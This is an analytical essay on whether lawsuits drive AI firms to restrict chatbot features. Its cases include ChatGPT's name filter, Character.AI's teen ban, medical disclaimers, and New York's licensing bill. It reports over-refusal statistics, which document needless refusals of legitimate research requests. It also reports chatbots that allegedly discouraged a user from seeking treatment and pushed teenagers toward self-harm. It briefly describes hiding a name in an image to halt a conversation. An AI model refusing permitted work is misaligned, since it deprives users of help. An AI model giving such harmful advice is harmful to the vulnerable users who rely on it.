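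*Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent from August for a system that would recognize people at an event and edit clips of them into a highlight reel. The patent is consistent with Parchomovsky and Stein's prediction that inventors would patent things they were afraid to sell, but large technology companies also patent many ideas they never planned to sell.

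### Why did ChatGPT's maker blur faces?

OpenAI gave several reasons at once for limiting what its software told blind people about faces, and part of the limit lasted only briefly.

Be My Eyes began testing the software in March 2023. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, used it to work out which dispenser in a hotel bathroom held the shampoo. By July the app had stopped describing people's faces to him, The New York Times reported in an article carried by Deccan Herald. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognized the company's head, Sam Altman, but not his employees. She said it might also mistake one famous technology executive for another. OpenAI also worried about what the model might say about a person's gender or emotional state.

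The article added that naming people could cause legal trouble in Illinois and Europe, but the reporter did not attribute that point to OpenAI. In September 2023, OpenAI itself listed "privacy considerations and the laws that govern them" among the risks of analyzing faces, along with harmful bias, in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, the safety report it published with the software. OpenAI and Microsoft were already defending a suit under the Illinois biometric law, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*.

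OpenAI treated describing a person differently from naming one. It planned to let Be My Eyes describe people's features, but in its own tests it had steered the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone. Biometric laws make a similar distinction because they mainly cover data that can identify a person. Be My Eyes also made this distinction, telling users that identification raised "very complicated legal issues" and that it was asking only for basic descriptions. But a firm unaware of the Illinois law might choose the same policy to protect people from stalkers, since a physical description is far less useful to a stalker than a name.

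It is also unclear why the descriptions came back. In September the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any picture that contained one, according to David Redmond, a blind user who wrote about the episode. Be My Eyes published its statement on Monday the 18th and updated its privacy policy the next morning, apparently for unrelated reasons. Shortly afterwards the app was describing faces again. The law had not changed, and although the new policy might have reduced the companies' legal exposure by getting clearer consent from users, it could not have supplied consent from other people in their photos. Users' fury may explain the reversal better. When Redmond asked the head of Be My Eyes what had happened, he confirmed only that the feature was working.

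Redmond had some sympathy with the privacy concerns. The app had once told him someone's name when he hadn't asked for it.

Blind people can now buy much of what OpenAI held back. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* describes apps that tell users how they look, and lists Envision's glasses among products that identify specific faces. Envision is far smaller than OpenAI or Meta and has less to lose in court. It also makes its products for blind people, who obviously need the feature, whereas OpenAI was about to release its software to everyone.

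### The names ChatGPT would not say

There is very strong evidence that a legal threat led OpenAI to restrict what ChatGPT says about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, though the firm has not admitted it. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and gave it 28 days to act. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year, ChatGPT was cutting off its answer whenever Hood's name came up, whatever the user had asked.

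The filter was a program outside the model, and the names caused no problems in OpenAI's interface for developers. OpenAI could not be sure of preventing false statements about Hood by deleting anything, because a language model generates its statements anew each time rather than storing them in a file that someone can correct. Blocking his name was crude, but it was easy and reliable.

In November 2024 users discovered that the name David Mayer had the same effect, and a search turned up four more. The reasons for blocking them are less clear:

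| Name | Known link to a complaint |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue for defamation |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Complained publicly about a false sexual harassment story, but did not sue |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to have his data deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain, US law professor | None |
| David Faber | None |
| David Mayer | None; OpenAI said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake |

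Only Hood is known to have threatened a lawsuit. Turley told reporters that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not on the list, and ChatGPT discussed him normally when Ars Technica tried his name. OpenAI may have seen little point in blocking his name after he sued, since that would not undo the statement he was suing over.

Ars Technica promised in its headline to explain ChatGPT's name filter, but Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that most of the article was speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter was known to have originated with Hood's complaint. Edwards has good evidence about Hood, but Techdirt's objection is fair for Zittrain and Faber. Techdirt thought blocking names was probably the cheapest way for an AI company to avoid nuisance threats.

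OpenAI loses almost no revenue by blocking one name, so even a small chance of a lawsuit makes the block worthwhile. That calculation would change if thousands of people made the same demand. Other people bear most of the burden of the block. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that someone could sabotage a conversation by hiding the name in faint letters in a picture of a math problem. ChatGPT read the name and stopped, and the user might have had no idea why.

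OpenAI had removed the block on David Mayer by 3 December 2024. The other five names still stopped ChatGPT at that time.

### Copyright and the end of Sora

Copyright owners can refuse to drop a lawsuit unless the company removes a feature. In October 2025 Udio, a service that generates songs from written prompts, settled with Universal Music and stopped letting users download their songs, though they could still create songs and play them on Udio's site. No other reason for the change seems likely, because downloads cost Udio little and its customers were angry to lose them. Copyright suits can also keep existing limits in place. In January 2025, in a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing song lyrics.

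OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to close Sora, its video generation app, is a much weaker example. Users had made unauthorized videos of public figures, and some celebrities' estates had complained. Axios's *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* observed that closing the app removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before the company sold shares to the public. That was Axios's inference, and the article gives other reasons that would have been enough. Sora used a lot of computing power and lost money. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, had told staff the week before that the company was pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and business customers.

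OpenAI also could have reduced the copyright risk without closing the app. Disney had agreed to license characters from its films for Sora and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but that deal collapsed after the shutdown. If copyright had been OpenAI's main worry, it would more likely have closed the unlicensed part of the service and kept the licensed part, along with Disney's investment.

### Teenagers on Character.AI

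On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its invented characters. The ban took full effect by 25 November. Until then, the company limited teenagers' chats to two hours a day, and later to less. It said it would build other activities for them, such as making videos and stories with the characters, and introduce a system for estimating users' ages.

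Several families had already sued Character.AI, and in May a federal court had let the *Garcia* case go ahead. The company's announcement did not mention the suits. Dupré reported in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Chief executive Karandeep Anand declined to discuss the suits with The New York Times.

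The announcement's wording fairly closely matches the theory in *Garcia* that the app's design was at fault. If a company expected to lose on that point, filtering out harmful messages would not be enough to protect it, because the plaintiffs could still object to the open-ended chat. But a company that had become worried about teenagers' emotional attachment to its characters could have used the same wording.

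Anand's worry seems to have been recent. In August he had told WIRED that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers made clear it was only entertainment. The company cited no internal safety research that might have changed his mind by October. Outside pressure had grown in the meantime. The FTC was asking seven companies, including Character.AI, how their chatbots affected children. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* that, in the month of the announcement, journalists found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had claimed to be a child.

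Character.AI cited part of its legal exposure when it mentioned regulators. The effect of the families' lawsuits is harder to judge. They attracted much of the publicity and probably some of the regulators' interest, so their effect may have been large even if nobody at the company was thinking about damages.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The settlement is a weak test of whether Character.AI would restore the feature once its legal exposure fell, because it dealt with past injuries. Any teenager harmed after the company lifted the ban could bring a new claim and cite the ban as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

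Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, called the ban a good first step but said it left in place the features that make users emotionally dependent, for adults as well as children. She also warned that suddenly losing access could harm teenagers who already depended on the characters.

### ChatGPT's restrictions and the abandoned adult mode

Sam Altman wrote in an October 2025 post, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health. He acknowledged that this had made the chatbot less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

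Altman did not mention lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI less than two months earlier, but Altman didn't say whether the restrictions began before or after the suit. Concern for vulnerable users could also explain the restrictions on its own. He then announced that OpenAI would relax most of them because it had reduced the serious mental health risks and had new tools, and that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations from about December. This counts against liability as the main cause, because OpenAI's legal exposure was not falling at the time. The company seems to have believed either that the new safeguards would protect it in court or that customers' complaints were doing it more harm than the suits would.

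The adult mode never arrived. OpenAI postponed it to early 2026 and then, in March, shelved it indefinitely. The company said that it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several other problems:

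- OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers trained them on it, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.
- Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees thought the project had nothing to do with OpenAI's mission.
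- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

In the same week, OpenAI told investors that the lawsuits over users' deaths, of which there were at least eight, were among the biggest risks to its business. Liability also makes some of the listed problems worse. If the age system wrongly classed 10% of minors as adults, 100,000 of every million minors who tried the adult mode would get in. Several states had passed or proposed laws requiring firms to check users' ages before showing them sexual material.

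The investors' objection resembles DuPont's reason for abandoning implant makers, but in the quoted remark they were talking about OpenAI's reputation. The technical failure could have stopped the project even if nobody could sue, since few companies would want to sell a product that generates illegal material. The adult mode is therefore weak evidence that liability holds features back.

### Restrictions meant to prevent misuse

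Anthropic gave a different reason for restricting access to its Mythos models in 2026, which was that people might misuse them. A firm worried about misuse has to consider who the user is and what the model would let that person do. Ring considered neither in Illinois, where Familiar Faces is unavailable to a blind grandmother and a stalker alike. The filter on Brian Hood's name also blocked harmless questions along with harmful ones, and most other people who might be defamed had no such filter.

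Fear of liability and concern for safety can lead to the same decision. A firm that expects to be sued over a cyberattack will want to keep its best hacking model away from criminals, just as a conscientious firm would. Liability is easiest to recognize as the motive when a limit makes little sense as a safety measure, because it depends on where the user lives or who has complained.

### How strong is the evidence in each case?

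| Feature | Date | Stated reason | Liability explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring's Familiar Faces, withheld in Illinois, Texas and Portland | From launch; still withheld in June 2026 | Biometric laws | Strong |
| Udio's song downloads | October 2025 | Settlement with Universal Music | Strong |
| ChatGPT answers naming Brian Hood | 2023 | None | Strong |
| ChatGPT answers with the five other names | Found in late 2024 | None, except an error for David Mayer | Weak to moderate |
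| Facebook's face recognition | November 2021 | Public concern and unclear rules | Fairly strong |
| Identifying people in photos with GPT-4 | 2023 | Privacy, the law and bias | Moderate |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | News reports and regulators' questions | Moderate for private suits, stronger if regulators count |
| Meta's NameTag code | June 2026 | No final decision on the feature | Weak; publicity fits better |
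| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions | 2025 | Care for vulnerable users | Weak to moderate |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | March 2026 | Need for more research | Weak |
| Sora | March 2026 | Focus on coding and business | Weak |

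## Why do chatbots still give medical and legal answers?

ChatGPT will interpret a blood test or draft a court motion for users in Illinois, where Ring does not offer facial recognition of visitors. A mistake in either task can do serious harm, and the user has a transcript to show a lawyer. Yet newer models give medical answers with fewer warnings, and OpenAI has launched a product devoted to health. This suggests that fear of lawsuits is not enough to make AI firms weaken a feature, because medical and legal answers should have been among the first they weakened.

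### The ban that OpenAI did not impose

OpenAI's rule against "tailored advice that requires a license" drew attention when its updated usage policies took effect on 29 October 2025. Posts on X claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer legal or medical questions, and some lawyers celebrated. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the rule was not new and that "model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. ChatGPT would still draft contracts on request. Anthropic had made a similar change to its policy that August, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*.

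In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the lawyer Brenda Leong said OpenAI meant the rule to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Anthony Davis, a specialist in legal ethics, explained that a malpractice claim normally requires some agreement to give legal advice, which the terms disclaim. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, thought OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms, but doubted the terms would be a sufficient defense.

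That doubt is reasonable. Tom's Guide read the rule as aimed at people who use ChatGPT's answers to advise others. If so, someone who asks about their own rash hasn't broken it, and OpenAI can't blame them for a violation. In most states, a seller also can't use a contract to escape strict liability when a defective product physically injures someone, so the terms would protect OpenAI more if courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

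AI firms can take some comfort from older cases about legal publishing. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court found that the website LegalZoom was not practicing law, because it only helped customers complete forms with information they supplied. ChatGPT goes further when it drafts a motion, since the model composes the argument. Bloomberg Government also cites the 1967 conviction of a man over a best-selling book of estate-planning advice. The conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds, but a chatbot differs from a book in that it responds to one person's situation.

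### Fewer warnings in the answers

A firm can also put its warning in the answer, where the user is much more likely to read it. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models included such warnings. They collected 500 medical questions based on common internet searches and 500 images each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions. Between February and April 2025, they submitted each question and image three times to models released from 2022 onward. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, and did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

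For the written questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had a disclaimer. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure is somewhat less reliable because it comes from only one model, but two of the 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, included no disclaimers.

The paper also reports that disclaimers for images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match its other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added disclaimers to 68.8% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A simple average of the four models would therefore be around 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a smaller one than the paper reports.

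These warnings are oddly placed if firms meant them to limit legal exposure. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can kill someone and is fairly easy to trace. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies may focus on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimate their liability for errors about drugs and tests.

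In the same study, models with more accurate diagnoses tended to include fewer disclaimers in answers about images (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have dropped the warnings because they trusted the newer models more. But accuracy rose and warnings declined over the same few years, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. The study used the models' developer interface, and consumer apps may add their own warnings.

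AI firms have resisted a legal duty to warn users. In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI services to tell users that the services' answers might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it. The groups raised constitutional objections, and Hochul worried that the bill covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Still, the companies' position fits a preference for keeping warnings in the terms of use, where they can help in court without putting users off.

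### ChatGPT Health and the suits over advice

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, lets users upload their medical records and receive personalized health advice, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*. This makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on its terms, which forbid tailored medical advice without a professional. OpenAI can argue that the service provides information and leaves treatment to doctors.

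Two suits ask courts to halt the service. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to FindLaw, he exchanged hundreds of messages with GPT-4o in 2025 about dizziness and changes in his blood pressure. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, ChatGPT allegedly replied that most people "simply don't understand".

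Winters accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. He seeks damages, the suspension of ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe, and stronger safeguards to stop ChatGPT from answering questions about specific treatments and diagnoses (NeuronFeed's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over ChatGPT health advice that nearly killed pastor*). OpenAI's spokesman responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026)). The case was still at an early stage in August.

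The parents of Sam Nelson also allege unlicensed practice. Nelson died in 2025 after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a plant-based drug. The suit alleges that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom. Some of the state suits also cover medical advice. One is Florida's, which EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes. Another is Iowa's, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*.

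The main case about legal advice was brought by an insurer, Nippon Life, and not by the ChatGPT user. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it, so she turned to ChatGPT. With its help she filed 21 motions and later a new lawsuit, according to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon Life then sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging interference with the settlement, abuse of the court process and the unlicensed practice of law (*Nippon v. Open AI Complaint*, 2026). The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*), and a permanent order against ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals (AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*).

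In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The suit was still pending on 9 October, when Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, noted the insurer's odd choice of statute. Nippon Life relied on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has had a law since 1917 that stops corporations from providing legal services, which looks like the obvious one to use against OpenAI.

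Even if that choice defeats the claim, others who face ChatGPT users in court could bring similar ones. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. Their opponents, who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, have to pay lawyers to answer these filings.

### New York's Senate Bill 7263

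State senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill in April 2025 that would have made such suits much easier to win. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025), covered medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy, psychology, social work, engineering, architecture, law and several other licensed professions. The amended version of May 2026, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), covers the same professions but forbids much less.

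| | Original bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses its technology to them | The same |
| What they may not allow | Any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would break licensing law if a person gave it | Knowingly letting the chatbot impersonate a professional, where a person doing so would break licensing law |
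| Notice that the user is talking to a chatbot | Required, but no defense | Required, but no defense |
| Users who deliberately get around the safeguards | No exception | Operator not liable |
| Who can sue | Anyone, for actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was willful | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day and court orders |

The rule on notices makes sense as an extension of licensing law. An unlicensed surgeon commits a crime even if the patient knows about the missing license, because the law forbids the practice as well as the deception. The rule is simpler to justify under the amended bill, because if a chatbot claims to be a doctor, a notice elsewhere on the page that it is a chatbot doesn't undo the claim. The amended bill also presumes that an operator knows a chatbot can't lawfully practice a profession, so the operator could not plead ignorance of that.

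Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, said that chatbots had given users false medical license numbers and that a company should be held responsible for this as a person would be. She said people could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional. The bill's original text did not contain that limit, so a chatbot that told users it had no qualifications could still have violated the bill by giving a detailed answer.

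Critics expected firms to respond by withdrawing useful answers. Roberts, the lawyer who had doubted OpenAI's terms, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that providers would probably disable or limit anything close to legal help, and that people without lawyers would lose the most. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicted that firms would filter or abandon riskier legal and health uses. The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the bill, but its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) warned of a chilling effect and recommended starting with the professions where mistakes matter most.

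Roberts also complained that the bill exempted the makers of models such as ChatGPT, which is only partly right. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, it would have been liable for ChatGPT's answers. The exemption would have applied when another company licensed OpenAI's technology for its own chatbot, so OpenAI would not have had DuPont's reason to cut off small customers.

The prediction about withdrawn answers is plausible for the original bill. Users would have had to prove only that an answer amounted to unlicensed practice and caused them a loss, without proving a design defect, so firms could have expected to pay for a larger share of harms. The prediction is much less plausible for the amended bill, because an operator could comply by training its chatbot never to claim a license. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* opposed the original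 bill and asked for a similar focus on impersonation. It also asked for protection for operators that clearly disclose they are offering an AI, which the amended bill does not provide.

Neither version became law. A Senate committee approved the original 6–0 in February, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots*. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the amended bill went to the Rules Committee on 5 June, as the legislature was finishing for the year. In August, Gonzalez introduced a close copy, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10675* (2026), which adds teachers. It also went to the Rules Committee.

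### What would a large verdict change?

One explanation is that few people have yet won compensation from an AI firm for bad medical or legal advice. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reported that Winters's suit was the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot had given harmful medical advice. By then, most of the disclaimers had been gone for over a year. OpenAI's conduct in October 2025 also fits this explanation. Families were already suing over suicides, and the company had just changed how ChatGPT responded to users in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, but it left ordinary medical and legal answers unchanged. Either the lawsuits or concern for vulnerable users would explain the difference.

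If firms keep giving medical and legal answers because they rarely pay for the harm, a large verdict should make them quickly withdraw or weaken those answers. The maker of the hypothetical symptom checker chose the weakened version once it expected to pay for more than about 1 in 27 harms. One verdict could push several companies past a similar threshold, including some that were not sued.

The launch of ChatGPT Health is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI expanded into health while its legal exposure was rising. Commercial value explains it better. A firm that earns a lot from health questions would treat damages as a cost of business, and might charge more or reserve detailed answers for subscribers. It would withdraw the answers that earn least, probably those it gives to free users.

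A company confident in its newer models would respond more narrowly. OpenAI could fix the kind of mistake that harmed Winters, who relied on GPT-4o, and argue that its current models are safer. But a jury would look at Winters's transcript rather than average accuracy.

If the plaintiff won, firms relying on their terms of use would care most about why. A ruling that the terms offer no protection would expose every firm with similar wording to liability. Firms would then probably bring back visible disclaimers before refusals, since disclaimers are less of a burden and leave the answer intact. A win for Nippon Life would worry firms more, because a notice to users cannot bind their opponent in a lawsuit.

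Winters and Nippon Life want damages and court orders that would restrict the answers directly. If they won only damages, OpenAI could choose to keep the feature and pay for the harm it causes. The court orders would remove that option.

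## Does weakening features make people safer?

If a court stopped ChatGPT from answering questions about treatment, ChatGPT could not talk anyone else out of going to the hospital, as it allegedly did with Scott Winters, but it also could not tell users that their symptoms were an emergency. Whether people end up safer depends on how the firm changes the feature and on what users do instead.

A firm facing a lawsuit can fix the fault, remove the feature or make its answers vaguer. In an invented example, 10,000 distressed teenagers talk to a chatbot in a year. It helps 300 of them get through a crisis or tell an adult. It also pushes 20 toward self-harm, mostly in long conversations where it gradually starts agreeing with whatever they say.

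| Response | Pushed toward self-harm | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 300 |
| Fix: retrain the model to stop agreeing | 5 | 290 |
| Remove: refuse to talk to teenagers | 0 | 0 |
| Make vaguer: give a hotline number and little else | 8 | 100 |

The fix keeps 15 teenagers from being pushed toward self-harm, but 10 others lose some help. Removing the feature protects 5 more but leaves another 290 without help, so it is the better choice only if pushing one teenager toward self-harm is worse than failing to help 58. Vague answers protect fewer teenagers than the fix does and deprive more of help. However, the firm pays nothing in court for lost help, and a stock reply is much cheaper than finding out why a model goes wrong in long conversations.

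No published study appears to measure both columns for a real chatbot.

### Teenagers who confide in chatbots

Many people might lose help. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health*, cites a survey in JAMA Pediatrics in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told no one. These users may not ask anyone else if the chatbot gives a vague answer, and other people are unlikely to notice a dangerous one. Education Week (2026) reported a 2025 survey by the child safety nonprofit Thorn in which 29% of minors had turned to chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic.

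*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many acted on what they read.

Newer chatbots respond better when a young person says outright that they want to die, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, and most have offered crisis resources in tests that imitate how teenagers talk. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, a chatbot produced harmful content 44% of the time, including a step-by-step suicide plan. A filter that reacts to alarming words would mostly catch the explicit statements that chatbots already handle fairly well.

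Chatbots can also help within limits instead of refusing. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as adolescents worried about their weight. When one persona kept asking how to lose weight quickly, the chatbots acknowledged the wish and explained why it was a bad idea at that age, but they didn't ask about the user's circumstances, so they could have missed an eating disorder. Asking would make the answer more useful, but a plaintiff could later claim that the firm ignored what the user told the chatbot.

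### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

The best-known tests of needless refusal use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found these tests "close to saturated" on six models, meaning the models rarely refused such questions. But progress has been uneven. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to answer as people of different backgrounds and found that needless refusals fell to almost zero in newer Llama models but rose in Google's Gemma 2. One version of Gemma 2 refused 13.18% of the time on one task.

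Results are very different for specialized work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests described nearly the same task but changed the protein, from an ordinary human one to one from a dangerous organism or toxin. Although every model received the same requests, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across models.

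The study also scored how well each model told the two extremes apart:

score = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement in catching high-risk requests, so it was probably refusing more harmless ones. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor sign of safety. Even the high-risk requests described legitimate research, so a model that refused all of them would also have obstructed useful work.

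Half of the 18 leading models often gave hedged or incomplete help with the high-risk requests. Counting only refusals misses these answers, so vague answers are harder to measure than removed features.

RefusalBench offers little support for liability as the cause of these refusals. American models did not refuse harmless requests significantly more often than Asian ones, and when refusals from models other than Anthropic's included a reason, it was usually safety policy or biological risk. But the comparison covered only 16 models, Asian firms can also face American lawsuits, and the reason given in a refusal may not be the firm's motive. No study seems to have measured needless refusals before and after a firm was sued.

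### Safety features that followed the suits

In September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that notify parents of possible safety problems in a teenager's use of ChatGPT. That same month, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the suit.

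On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belonged to minors (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). On 27 February, OpenAI promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user might need support. The same post also covered the coordinated suits in California. In August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic chat (Slashdot, *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, 2026).

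All these changes came after families began suing, and none removed ChatGPT's ability to discuss mental health. They are the best evidence that liability can improve a chatbot's design rather than merely weaken it, much as medical devices seem to have become safer after litigation. It is unclear how much the suits contributed. OpenAI released parental controls so soon after the Raine suit that it may already have been working on them. It also needed age estimates for its planned adult mode, and regulators and the press were asking about children throughout.

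The connection is clearer in social media, where Meta agreed to change its platforms as part of an $18 billion settlement. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that AI companies have begun adopting age checks and restricted versions for minors, as social media companies did earlier.

It is also unclear how well the new features work. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT for Teens and advised teenagers not to use it. *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026) reports that the chatbot blocked sexual role-play but that alerts rarely reached parents. OpenAI objected to the test method, saying that the link to a parent's account takes several hours to become active. Alerts that seldom arrive protect few teenagers, but OpenAI can still cite the feature in court.

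### What happened to Character.AI's teenagers?

Character.AI banned open-ended chat for all users under 18 on a known date, so researchers could have compared teenagers before and after the ban. No survey or usage data seems to show where these users went or whether fewer of them came to harm.

Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) quotes one teenager who "cried over it for days". Researchers who had studied young users wrote in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) that the ban also ended playful and creative uses.

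Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age restriction locked them out. Others accepted limits on sexual content but wanted to keep the emotional and creative uses. Another user described a chatbot that continued a sexual scene after they said they were underage, a kind of fault that a narrower fix should address.

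These posts may not be typical. A program estimated which authors were teenagers, few of the posts can be linked to Character.AI's ban, and teenagers who were better off without the app had less reason to write about it.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a technology policy think tank, also prefers targeted safeguards to blanket bans. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, was more impressed by Character.AI's ban. He told Bloomberg Law that he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025).

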